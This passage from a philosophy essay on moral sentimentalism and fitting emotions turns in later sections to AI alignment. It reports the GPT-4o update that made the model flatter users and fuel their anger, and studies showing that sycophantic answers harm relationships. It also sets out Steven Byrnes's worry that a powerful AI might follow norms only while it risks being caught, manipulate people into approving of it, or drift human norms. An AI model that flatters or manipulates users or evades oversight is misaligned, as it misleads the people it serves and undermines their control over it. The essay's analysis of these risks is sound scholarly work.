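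D'Arms and Jacobson answer by asking how a person who has the emotion sees its object. When you admire someone, you see her as having achieved something significant, so only facts about her achievement can make your admiration fitting. The demon's threat isn't such a fact. When you envy a colleague, you see her as a rival who has something desirable that you lack. If she got the promotion you wanted, and it was worth having, your envy may be fitting. It may also be petty, unkind to a friend and bad for your sleep. Those are good reasons not to envy her, but they don't show that your envy misrepresents anything.

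D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that a feeling is unfitting because it would be wrong to have it. They also think that an unfitting feeling can do someone credit. Their example is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Guilt isn't fitting, since he did nothing wrong, but we admire him for feeling it. For the same reason, they deny that a fitting feeling is whatever a virtuous person would feel, since a virtuous person might envy nobody, even if her colleagues are enviable.

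This solution is convincing for threats and bribes but less so for some moral considerations. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, discusses D'Arms and Jacobson's case of Ben, who is ashamed of his parents because they were poor immigrants. Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson think this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't affect whether his shame is accurate. Yao replies that Beth may be saying something about accuracy. She may think that a person with the right values would base his self-esteem only on what he is responsible for, and would then see that his parents' poverty is no disgrace to him. Yao's reading seems more natural. If it is right, we can't decide which reasons are of the wrong kind without first taking a view about what is worth being ashamed of.

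### Natural emotions and Agamemnon's guilt

In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson concentrate on what they call sentimental values, such as the funny, the shameful, the disgusting and the fearsome, which they think moral philosophers have neglected. They explain each value by an emotion found in all cultures. Their provisional list of natural emotions includes anger, contempt, envy, fear, guilt and shame, and they identify most of these by what they move people to do. A frightened person, for example, tries to avoid a threat, whether by running, freezing or kicking. D'Arms argues that because shame is common to all human beings, cultures that disagree about whether it is shameful to back down from a fight are giving competing answers to the same question.

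D'Arms and Jacobson don't accept the corresponding formula for wrongness, at least when the feeling is guilt. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can succeed at Troy. Even if this was what he morally ought to do, he still betrayed her, and D'Arms and Jacobson think guilt is a fitting response to a betrayal. If they are right, an act can merit guilt without being wrong.

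Olson (2023), in a review also titled *Rational Sentimentalism*, replies that betraying someone is always wrong in one respect, even if other considerations make it permissible overall. Agamemnon's guilt then fits his act as a betrayal, but not as a way of saving the expedition. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the formula less useful. We usually want to know whether an act is wrong overall, and we can't find out by asking whether Agamemnon should feel terrible, because he should either way.

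The version with blame does a little better. A stranger who agrees that Agamemnon had to do it has no obvious reason to blame him. But his wife Clytemnestra blamed him, and her anger seems at least as fitting as his guilt. A defender of the formula might have to say that an act is wrong only if blame is fitting for people with no personal tie to those involved, which is close to Adam Smith's view.

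### Does "fitting" bring back reason?

Clarke said that some actions are fit for certain relations between people and that we know this by reason. Neo-sentimentalists say that some feelings are fit for certain actions, and a rationalist will ask how they know that. Several philosophers who accept a similar formula are not sentimentalists. A. C. Ewing held in 1948 that the fittingness of an attitude is a fact independent of our minds, which we grasp by intellectual intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such views abandon the main motives for being a sentimentalist. If we know by reason when blame is fitting, feelings are part of the definition of wrongness but don't determine what is wrong.

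McDowell and Wiggins accept that their account is circular. An act is wrong if it merits blame, and we rely on other moral beliefs to decide whether it does. They think this is harmless, because they aren't trying to define wrongness for someone with no moral ideas. We can never suspend all our moral beliefs at once, but we can examine any one of them in light of the rest. Yao defends this approach. On this view, nobody can understand a word like "shameful" without having at least partly taken on the values that give the word its point, so anyone who tries to justify those values from outside will lose track of what people mean. McDowell imagines a woman whose culture uses all its moral language to manipulate people. She can't justify a moral claim to anyone, and what she needs is a culture in which people give each other reasons, not a better theory of moral facts.

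This is a good answer to someone who demands a definition. It is less satisfying when two cultures each have a rich moral language and examine their beliefs carefully, but disagree about who deserves blame. McDowell can say that one of them is mistaken, but only by relying on his own moral beliefs. Price would say much the same about self-evident truths. Unlike Price, sensibility theorists think a person needs certain feelings to understand moral words. But their account gives feelings no priority over values, so it is not clear that it still explains morality by sentiment.

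Christine Tappolet avoids the circle by treating fittingness as accuracy. If Pierre is admirable, it is correct to admire him, in the same way that it is correct to believe that snow is white. On her account, this correctness is like truth and doesn't consist in reasons or obligations. The demon is no problem for her, since threatening people doesn't make the demon admirable. But she is a realist about value. She thinks that admiration is correct because Pierre is admirable, not the other way round. Burnet could have accepted nearly all of her account. If she is right, wrongness doesn't depend on blame, and emotions matter mainly because they help us to detect wrongness.

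D'Arms and Jacobson also appeal to accuracy, but they want to start from the emotions. According to D'Arms, even the category of dangerous things exists only because people are prone to fear. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without mentioning our responses. Fear looks like a difficult case for them, since a rotten bridge is likely to kill people whether or not they are prone to fear. D'Arms could reply that many likely harms, such as a small tax bill, aren't dangers, and that we pick out the dangers by thinking about what to fear. That may be so, but the severity and likelihood of the harm would explain much of the difference. *The alchemists (2025)* raises a related doubt about whether D'Arms and Jacobson can ground values in human sentiments and still treat facts about those values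 as fundamental.

D'Arms and Jacobson try to justify calling anger fitting by pointing to human concerns that are deep and wide. A concern is deep if people couldn't get rid of it, or could do so only at great sacrifice, and wide if it shows up in many of their other commitments. People care in this way about what others do and why, so on this view anger is sometimes fitting. Olson objects that hostility to outsiders may also be deep and wide. D'Arms and Jacobson answer that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but then, as Olson says, it is unclear why it couldn't undermine anger and the wish to retaliate. Yao similarly objects that they infer what we have reason to care about from what it is natural to care about. Both objections seem right. D'Arms and Jacobson rely on reflection to determine which natural feelings count, and a rationalist will want to know what standard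 we use when we reflect.

The remaining answer comes from Adam Smith, who complained that the philosophers of his day made virtue a matter of fitting feelings but gave no exact measure of fitness. He thought the only such measure was the sympathy of an impartial and well-informed spectator. Kauppinen, in an encyclopedia entry, takes Smith to mean that an act is wrong if it is fitting to resent the person who does it, and that resentment is fitting if such a spectator would endorse it. We can describe the spectator without using the word "fitting", so this account isn't circular in the way McDowell's is.

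Whether Smith can deal with the demon depends on what endorsement is. If the spectator only has to think your admiration is a good idea, she will endorse it, because it keeps you safe. But by endorsement Smith usually means that she comes to share the feeling when she imagines your situation. If she imagines being threatened by a demon, she will feel fear and perhaps a strong wish to admire it, but she won't admire it. On this reading, she doesn't endorse your admiration, which is the right result.

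Smith's account has a stranger result for envy. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, a spectator with no stake in it can probably share your disappointment, but not your grudge against the colleague. Envy would then never be fitting, and D'Arms and Jacobson would accuse Smith of the moralistic fallacy. The charge is fair if he is explaining what makes people enviable. It matters much less if he is explaining wrongness, because when we ask whether someone deserves blame, we want to exclude grudges that only an interested party could feel. Excluding them would also explain why Clytemnestra's anger doesn't show that Agamemnon acted wrongly.

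Of these answers, Smith's seems the best for a sentimentalist, because he still lets feelings determine what is wrong and specifies which feelings count. But his account faces all the difficulties about ideal observers, including the possibility that two of them might disagree. It also works only if informed and impartial human sympathy leads people to roughly the same resentments. McDowell doesn't have to assume this, but he can't tell us what makes blame fitting.

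### Fear of the dog

If blame is sometimes fitting, feeling it may also be evidence that someone has done wrong. Epistemic sentimentalists often compare emotion with sight, which justifies beliefs without argument unless there is reason to distrust it. To extend this to indignation, they have to reject Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. A feeling can support the belief that an act is wrong in the way visual experience supports a belief about colour only if the feeling represents the act as wrong.

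Most of them also deny that emotions are beliefs. A nervous passenger may know that flying is safer than driving and still be afraid, but she is less irrational than someone who believes both that the flight is safe and that it isn't. Kauppinen, who thinks moral appearances are emotions of this kind, recalls first seeing that torture is wrong when he read about it in Holocaust literature as a teenager, and says that the experience gripped him as no insight into logic ever has. But a powerful impression can still be false, and people who were outraged by interracial marriages presumably found their outrage gripping too.

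Michael Brady objects that we treat emotion and sight differently. If you tell a friend that you can see a dog outside, she is unlikely to ask why. If you tell her that you are afraid of the dog, she may reasonably ask why. And if she asks why you think a bridge is dangerous, you probably won't answer that you are afraid of it. Brady concludes that we expect people to justify their emotions but accept their perceptions without further justification. He adds that if fear were evidence of danger, it would justify itself, because a dangerous thing is one that merits fear. But being afraid can't show that your fear is merited.

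The usual reply to the first objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that emotions rest on other beliefs and perceptions. J.'s sister is angry with the neighbour because she believes that J. worked all day and got no lunch. If she has no good grounds for that belief, her anger doesn't support her moral judgement either, so it is reasonable to ask what she is angry about. But believing that J. got no lunch isn't the same as believing that the neighbour wronged him. Robert Cowan argues that when the belief underlying an emotion is justified, the emotion can justify the further moral belief by itself. When someone asks why the neighbour was wrong, J.'s sister mentions the lunch and not her anger, because her anger makes it seem obvious to her that the lunch is a reason.

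Jonathan Mitchell similarly argues that a feeling doesn't justify itself. When you are afraid of a dog, the dog seems to you to call for fear. Otherwise, your fear would baffle you. But the dog may turn out to be harmless. The evidence of danger is that the dog is about to attack, and being afraid helps you appreciate this fact as a reason.

Mitchell's reply is fair, but it gives up part of the comparison with sight. If the dog's behaviour is the evidence, someone who notices it calmly seems to have as much reason as you do to think the dog dangerous. Cowan claims more, but he still has to show that anger adds support for the moral belief and doesn't merely lead the sister to form it. A rationalist would say she could infer the wrong from the lunch by understanding what people owe to those who help them.

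Emotions also depend on what people care about. You are sad about a broken vase only if you wanted to keep it. This dependence normally counts against treating an appearance as evidence. If a rock looks like a gold nugget to you because you badly want gold, you aren't justified in thinking it is gold. An epistemic sentimentalist can say that the sister's concern for J. is proper and the prospector's greed isn't. But the sentimentalist then needs a way to tell which concerns are proper, and if she relies on further emotions, the same question arises about the concerns behind those.

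Perhaps people could learn to have more accurate feelings. John Allman and Jim Woodward compare moral intuition with the skill of an experienced nurse, who can often tell at once which treatment a sick baby needs without being able to say how she knows. She learned this by treating many babies and seeing whether they got better. It isn't clear what would provide similar feedback in morality. Peter Railton suggests empathy. J.'s neighbour can learn through empathy that he has upset people, but he can't so easily learn whether they are right to be upset, which he needs to know to learn when blame is fitting.

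A sentimentalist like Smith has some advantage here over Tappolet. He thinks the impartial spectator's resentment determines what is wrong, which gives him a reason to trust resentment felt from that standpoint. Tappolet has to explain why our emotions would be good at detecting values that don't depend on them.

Brady thinks that emotions are useful mainly because they make us look for reasons. J.'s sister may be so angry about the lunch that she asks him what happened, and learns that the neighbour had called him down to eat and he had said he wasn't hungry. If her anger hadn't made her ask, she might never have found out that it wasn't fitting.

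## Learning human values from approval and sympathy

J.'s sister could check whether her anger was justified by asking her brother what had happened. People who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on human reactions can rarely do this, because they collect thousands of reactions from strangers and seldom know what prompted them. They can train a system on the approval people express, or try to specify what people would approve of from a better standpoint. They might also build something like sympathy into the system.

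### A reward for being preferred

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. To improve its answers, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a second program, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If r(a) is the score of answer a, developers commonly assume that

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

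The left side is the probability that a rater prefers a to b. It is one half when the two scores are equal and gets closer to 1 as a's lead grows.

Suppose J.'s neighbour asks a chatbot whether he treated J. badly. One answer assures him that he did nothing wrong, and the other tells him that he owes J. an apology. If 73% of raters prefer the flattering answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. If 90% preferred it, the difference would be about 2.2. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-reward answers more often, which in this case makes it flatter users more.

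Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so a high score means only that people would prefer an answer to the alternatives, not that it is good. The formula also gives a rater who slightly prefers the flattering answer as much weight as one who finds it appalling. And the 73% could mean that every rater was undecided, or that most firmly wanted flattery and a minority firmly rejected it.

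Hume would also want to know whether the raters were pleased out of sympathy or self-interest. If the neighbour rates the answers himself, his pleasure probably comes from self-interest. Paid raters are better judges because they have no stake in the quarrel, but they read only the neighbour's side, and nobody asks them to imagine J. on the roof. Batson's students were in a similar situation when they moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list.

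### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of giving them good answers. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

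OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and later called this the wrong decision.

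This can happen without anyone wanting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer to J.'s neighbour 0.6 higher than the flattering one, while the thumbs score the flattering answer 1 higher. If the developers give the thumbs half weight, the frank answer wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If they give them full weight, the flattering answer wins by 1 to 0.6. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs.

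Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found the same sycophancy in 11 models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

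That last result is the most worrying for anybody who trains a system on approval, because people preferred the answers that did the damage. Adam Smith's claim that biased praise doesn't satisfy us may be true of people who notice the bias, but these participants apparently didn't notice it or didn't mind.

### An artificial spectator

An obvious remedy is to train a system on what people would approve of if they knew the facts, were impartial and had thought about it. Such people might still disagree. A more basic practical difficulty is that nobody can collect ratings from them, so developers have to predict their reactions from the ratings of ordinary people.

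Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, makes the more modest proposal that AI should supplement the spectator we imagine, not replace it. He lists three common criticisms of Smith: the spectator will share our society's biases, we have no clear procedure for consulting it, and we can't tell in advance whether its verdict is justified. He thinks AI might help with the biases because a system can learn from many more kinds of social circumstances than any one person will encounter. It might also help with the procedure, since we know how to put a question to a program.

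If J.'s neighbour has no memory of manual work to draw on, as de Grouchy might suspect, a system that has learned from the accounts of thousands of builders could help him by describing J.'s afternoon.

Tomczak writes that an AI that knows nothing beyond our society can't be a meaningful impartial spectator, and that it may amplify our mistakes by repeating them to us. If its verdict differs from ours, we may have no way to tell which is better justified, even if we understand how it reached its answer. He also thinks a spectator has to understand emotions, because there can be no true sympathy without this. He therefore leaves responsibility for the decision with the person who asks. Another system he considers would consult several artificial moral agents before acting, each dealing with one kind of ethical problem. That seems only to move the difficulty, since somebody would have to choose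 the agents and decide what happens when they disagree.

Whether an artificial spectator needs feelings depends on what we want from it. If it only helps the neighbour to picture J.'s situation, it needs them no more than a novel does. If its verdict is supposed to settle whether he acted wrongly, then on Smith's theory someone has to sympathise. A defender could say that the system only predicts what a sympathetic and impartial person would feel, as a barometer predicts rain. We can check a barometer against the weather, but to check the system we would need examples of impartial reactions, and whoever picks these out from the many partial ones is already using a standard of impartiality.

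The neighbour also needs a spectator most when he doesn't want to hear its judgement. A commercial chatbot that learns from his thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is therefore a particularly bad candidate for that role.

### Observed values and ethical principles

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to deriving ethics from observation. They point out that "values" can mean either what people value or the ethical principles that ought to guide them. We can discover what people value by watching or asking them. But anyone who concludes that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest is trying to derive an "ought" from an "is".

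A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have accepted slavery. The designer could reasonably keep the bad behaviour out of the training data, but the machine's ethics would then come from the principles of whoever filtered the data, and that person ought to state and defend them.

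One of their examples is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from people on Twitter and soon produced racist and misogynistic messages like those some users had sent it. Another is a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, but only because its designers had chosen considerate pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle. A third is Moral Machine, a website that has collected more than 30 million responses about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. If its designers leave race out of the scenarios, they avoid building racial prejudice into cars, but they also make an ethical choice themselves. The results are then neither an accurate record of people's values nor a justified standard.

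Kim and colleagues would start from principles that don't rest on observation, and use observation to find out whether an action meets them. They discuss three such principles, which require an agent to act for reasons that can be generalised, to maximise utility, and to respect other people's autonomy. For example, if a principle forbids using someone's labour without his consent, a machine would have to rely on observation to find out whether he had consented.

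Their objection is decisive against anyone who treats the raters' 73% as a moral finding. It is weaker against a theory like Smith's, which uses people's reactions only as evidence of what an impartial spectator would resent. Kim and colleagues can fairly ask how Smith knows that this spectator's resentment settles what is wrong, since he didn't learn that from observation. But the same question applies to their own principles, which they say they aren't trying to defend in detail. The requirement that reasons can be generalised also looks vulnerable to the trouble Kant had with the wording of maxims. So the objection shows that designers need a moral standard they haven't simply taken from the data, but not that the standard has to come from reason.

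### Byrnes's two rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has looked at how an AI system could have social drives of its own. The kind of system he is interested in, which nobody has built yet, would learn roughly as the human brain does. He thinks the brain repeats and seeks out whatever has brought it reward, and that evolution determined what counts as rewarding. Programmers would have to decide this for an artificial system, so he studies human drives for ideas.

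In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes suggests that much of human social life depends on one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the compassion/spite circuit. Its effect depends on whether we regard another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
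| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AI if he could, perhaps by having it regard everybody as a friend.

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see a friend suffer. It also works at a distance, so it hurts to learn that a friend abroad is ill. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a large spider felt bad, we would soon learn to close our eyes and stop worrying about it. He thinks the brain avoids this because it generalises before it issues the reward, so believing there is a spider nearby feels bad too.

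This does what Hume thought enlivened ideas did, without requiring an idea of pain to be a faint pain. But Byrnes's circuit is still a hypothesis. He has said that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would register friends and enemies.

Approval Reward makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire think well of us. Since rewards can come from thoughts, we also enjoy imagining their approval. Byrnes suspects that some people do this as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and thinks this is what pride is. People may even care how a cartoon character would judge them. Enjoying imagined approval would explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching.

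This is close to Smith's account of conscience, but Smith's imagined spectator is impartial and well informed, while Byrnes's imagined audience is our friends and idols. A boy whose idols admire ruthlessness will be proud of being ruthless. Byrnes can explain why the boy wants approval, but he needs something more to explain whose approval is worth having.

One reader raised a different difficulty. If my friends admire honesty, I can win their approval by being honest, but it's less clear why I should punish other people for lying. Punishing liars would impress my friends only if they already took it as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone then learns to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and can use it to impress others. This is plausible, but it means that disapproval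 begins with plain anger, which suits Prinz's view better than Hume's or Slote's.

### Drugged drinks and unchecked power

Sympathy Reward gives people a motive to relieve suffering, but also a motive to stop noticing it. *Social drives 1* lists several ways to stop noticing. We can look away, or come to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, hardly a person, or perfectly well.

Sympathy Reward can also lead people to override what others want. By itself, it would give us some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks we usually don't want to do such things because Approval Reward gives us a motive not to. He fears that a very powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everybody to tables and keep them on heroin.

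In notes published in July 2026, Byrnes is far from sure that adding Approval Reward would make such a system safe. The system might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also follow human norms only while it risked being caught. A system much more powerful than everyone else would run no such risk, like Hume's sensible knave if he had nobody to fear.

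Byrnes considers both sides of the knave's case. On the pessimistic side, when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. On the optimistic side, he doesn't much mind annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he is really moved by pride in being honest, and that this pride could survive a great difference in power but wouldn't necessarily do so. This is a fair description of an honest person, but it rests on one man's introspection, and he has never had the kind of power he is worried about.

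He also worries that a system with both drives might gradually shift people's norms until they accepted the drugs. He replies that a far-sighted system that cared about norms would notice the drift and object to it. He also argues that if Sympathy Reward were extremely strong, it would override every other motive, and if it were extremely weak, it would do nothing, so there should be settings in between at which it has some influence without taking over. He admits that nobody knows what these settings are. The argument isn't conclusive either, because a small increase in strength might take the system straight from one extreme to the other.

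The difficulty with GPT-4o reappears here. Byrnes thinks a system seeking approval would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across. It would flatter people if it cared about their immediate approval, and might manipulate them into approving if it cared about their approval in the long run.

He would therefore rely partly on a different drive, a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He hopes this would combine with Approval Reward to produce pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. His favourite plan is to have such a system study the dangers of advanced AI and discuss the options with us. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem worse.

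Byrnes doesn't claim to derive morality from the two drives, and his plan shows why that would be hard. He would remove spite and strengthen the love of truth. He is also inclined to have the system care directly about people but not about animals. It would treat animals well only as far as people wanted it to. These may be sensible decisions, but they don't follow from either drive. Hume's townspeople could have had as much sympathy and desire for approval as anyone else without caring about people across the river.

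### GPT-5 and the dead dog

Today's language models readily produce moral judgements, though nobody has given them Byrnes's drives. If the models have no feelings, this looks like a problem for sentimentalism.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on stories like Haidt's about Julie and Mark, in which people break a taboo without harming anyone. The models' verdicts were similar to those of human participants, though slightly more lenient. The models also rated how harmful each act was and how much it bothered them. As with people, their ratings of how much an act bothered them predicted how wrong they rated it, but their harm ratings didn't.

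In a second study, the researchers asked GPT-5 for help with such acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped anyway. It always refused comparison requests that had an openly malicious purpose. The researchers conclude that these models' actions diverge from their moral judgements, at least when an act does no harm.

An internalist about motivation might say that GPT-5 therefore wasn't making moral judgements at all. An externalist could compare it with the woman who stopped helping the sick but still thought she ought to. But it isn't clear that GPT-5's judgements and actions conflicted. A librarian may fetch a book she finds disgusting because she believes readers should choose for themselves. Similarly, someone could think it wrong to eat one's dead dog and also wrong to stop the owner from doing so. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse certain harmful requests, so GPT-5's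 refusal in a case involving malice and compliance in a harmless one may reflect that training more than any general gap between judgement and action.

The finding about being bothered is also less striking because people often write "that's wrong" and "that bothers me" together when they discuss taboos, and a program that predicts text well should reproduce the connection. A high rating for being bothered doesn't show that anything bothered GPT-5.

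### Feeling joy, I am buying a puppy

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether emotional words change a model's verdicts. They took short descriptions of everyday conduct, such as buying a pedigree puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and had GPT-5.1 write two more versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For the puppy example, one version might begin "Feeling joy" and the other "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated each version separately on a scale from 1, a clear moral violation, to 7, entirely acceptable or praiseworthy.

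The table gives the average change in rating for some of the models on 4,678 situations that people tend to disagree about. The bottom row comes from four human annotators, who rated 100 random situations from the same collection.

| Judge | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
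| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Most models gave higher ratings when the emotion was positive, and most gave lower ratings when it was negative. The smaller models' ratings generally changed the most. Remorse was an exception, since it is unpleasant but led to higher acceptability ratings.

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, a woman says that she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two of her reasons are reasonable (it is their anniversary, it is her birthday) and two are not (his brother has died, she cheated on him). The researchers counted a reversal if the unreasonable claims got higher ratings than the reasonable ones after they added an emotion. The highest rate, 20% of groups, was for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with negative emotions. The rate was 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash,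 and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since.

The annotators showed no consistent pattern. With negative emotions, one annotator's average rating fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. Only one of the four shifted in the same direction as most models with both kinds of emotion. Saim and Jiang conclude that emotion affects the judgement of models and people differently. This is probably true of the smallest models. But four people is a very small sample, and they didn't rate the claims about what people deserve, so there is no human figure to compare with the 20%. Their average changes were also about as small as GPT-5.1's, although the change for negative emotions was in the opposite direction.

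This experiment adds a feeling to the person being judged, whereas the studies with hypnosis and bad smells added one to the judge. Smith would expect the feelings of the person being judged to affect the judgement. Someone who cuts his daughter off from the internet out of anger seems worse than someone who does it out of compassion, and if he feels remorse, he at least shares some of our view of what he did. So a changed rating isn't always a mistake, but it does look like one when, with "feeling sad" added, it is rated more reasonable for a woman to expect dinner because she cheated than because it is her birthday.

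### Judgement without feeling, or borrowed verdicts

A rationalist can take these results as evidence that moral judgement doesn't require feeling. GPT-5 apparently has no disgust, yet it condemns the same taboo acts that people do. If it can reproduce the pattern that Haidt took as a sign of emotional judgement, perhaps people don't need emotion to judge that way either.

A sentimentalist will answer that the models' verdicts come from people who feel. The models learned from text by people who were disgusted, indignant or ashamed, and developers then trained them on human raters' preferences. The models would then be like Prinz's Mary, who had only her books. On this reading, their success is evidence that people record their feelings in detail when they write.

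The sentimentalist's answer seems to better explain where the models' verdicts came from, since nobody disputes that the models learned from human text. But it defends some forms of sentimentalism better than others. Someone who thinks that moral judgement depends on feelings somewhere in its history can accept that the models make genuine moral judgements. So can someone who, like Sayre-McCord's Hume, thinks that a judge only has to believe something about how people would feel. A philosopher who thinks that every judge must have feelings of her own has to deny that the models are judging. She may be right, but she can't use their lack of judgement as evidence for her theory, because the theory is her reason for thinking they lack it.

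The rationalist doesn't gain much either. A model that has read millions of condemnations of cruelty may have worked out that cruelty is wrong, or may only be repeating what people wrote. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from reproduced training data the facsimile problem, a term they take from Haas and colleagues. We normally explain a person's sensible answers by her understanding of morality, but Freire and colleagues argue that we can't assume the same explanation for a language model.

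The experiments also don't establish that the models feel nothing. Freire and colleagues think human-like conversation isn't enough evidence that a model has experiences, which seems right, but it isn't evidence that a model lacks them either. A rating of 6 for being bothered would look the same whether or not the model felt anything.

A more informative experiment would train a model on text from which researchers had removed all moral verdicts and all expressions of approval, disgust and indignation. If the model still produced the judgement that J.'s neighbour owed him something, the rationalist would have a much stronger case. But the text would be very hard to prepare. Researchers would have to remove the words "sponger" and "generous", and perhaps the story of the lunch too, since people probably wouldn't have told it if it hadn't annoyed them.
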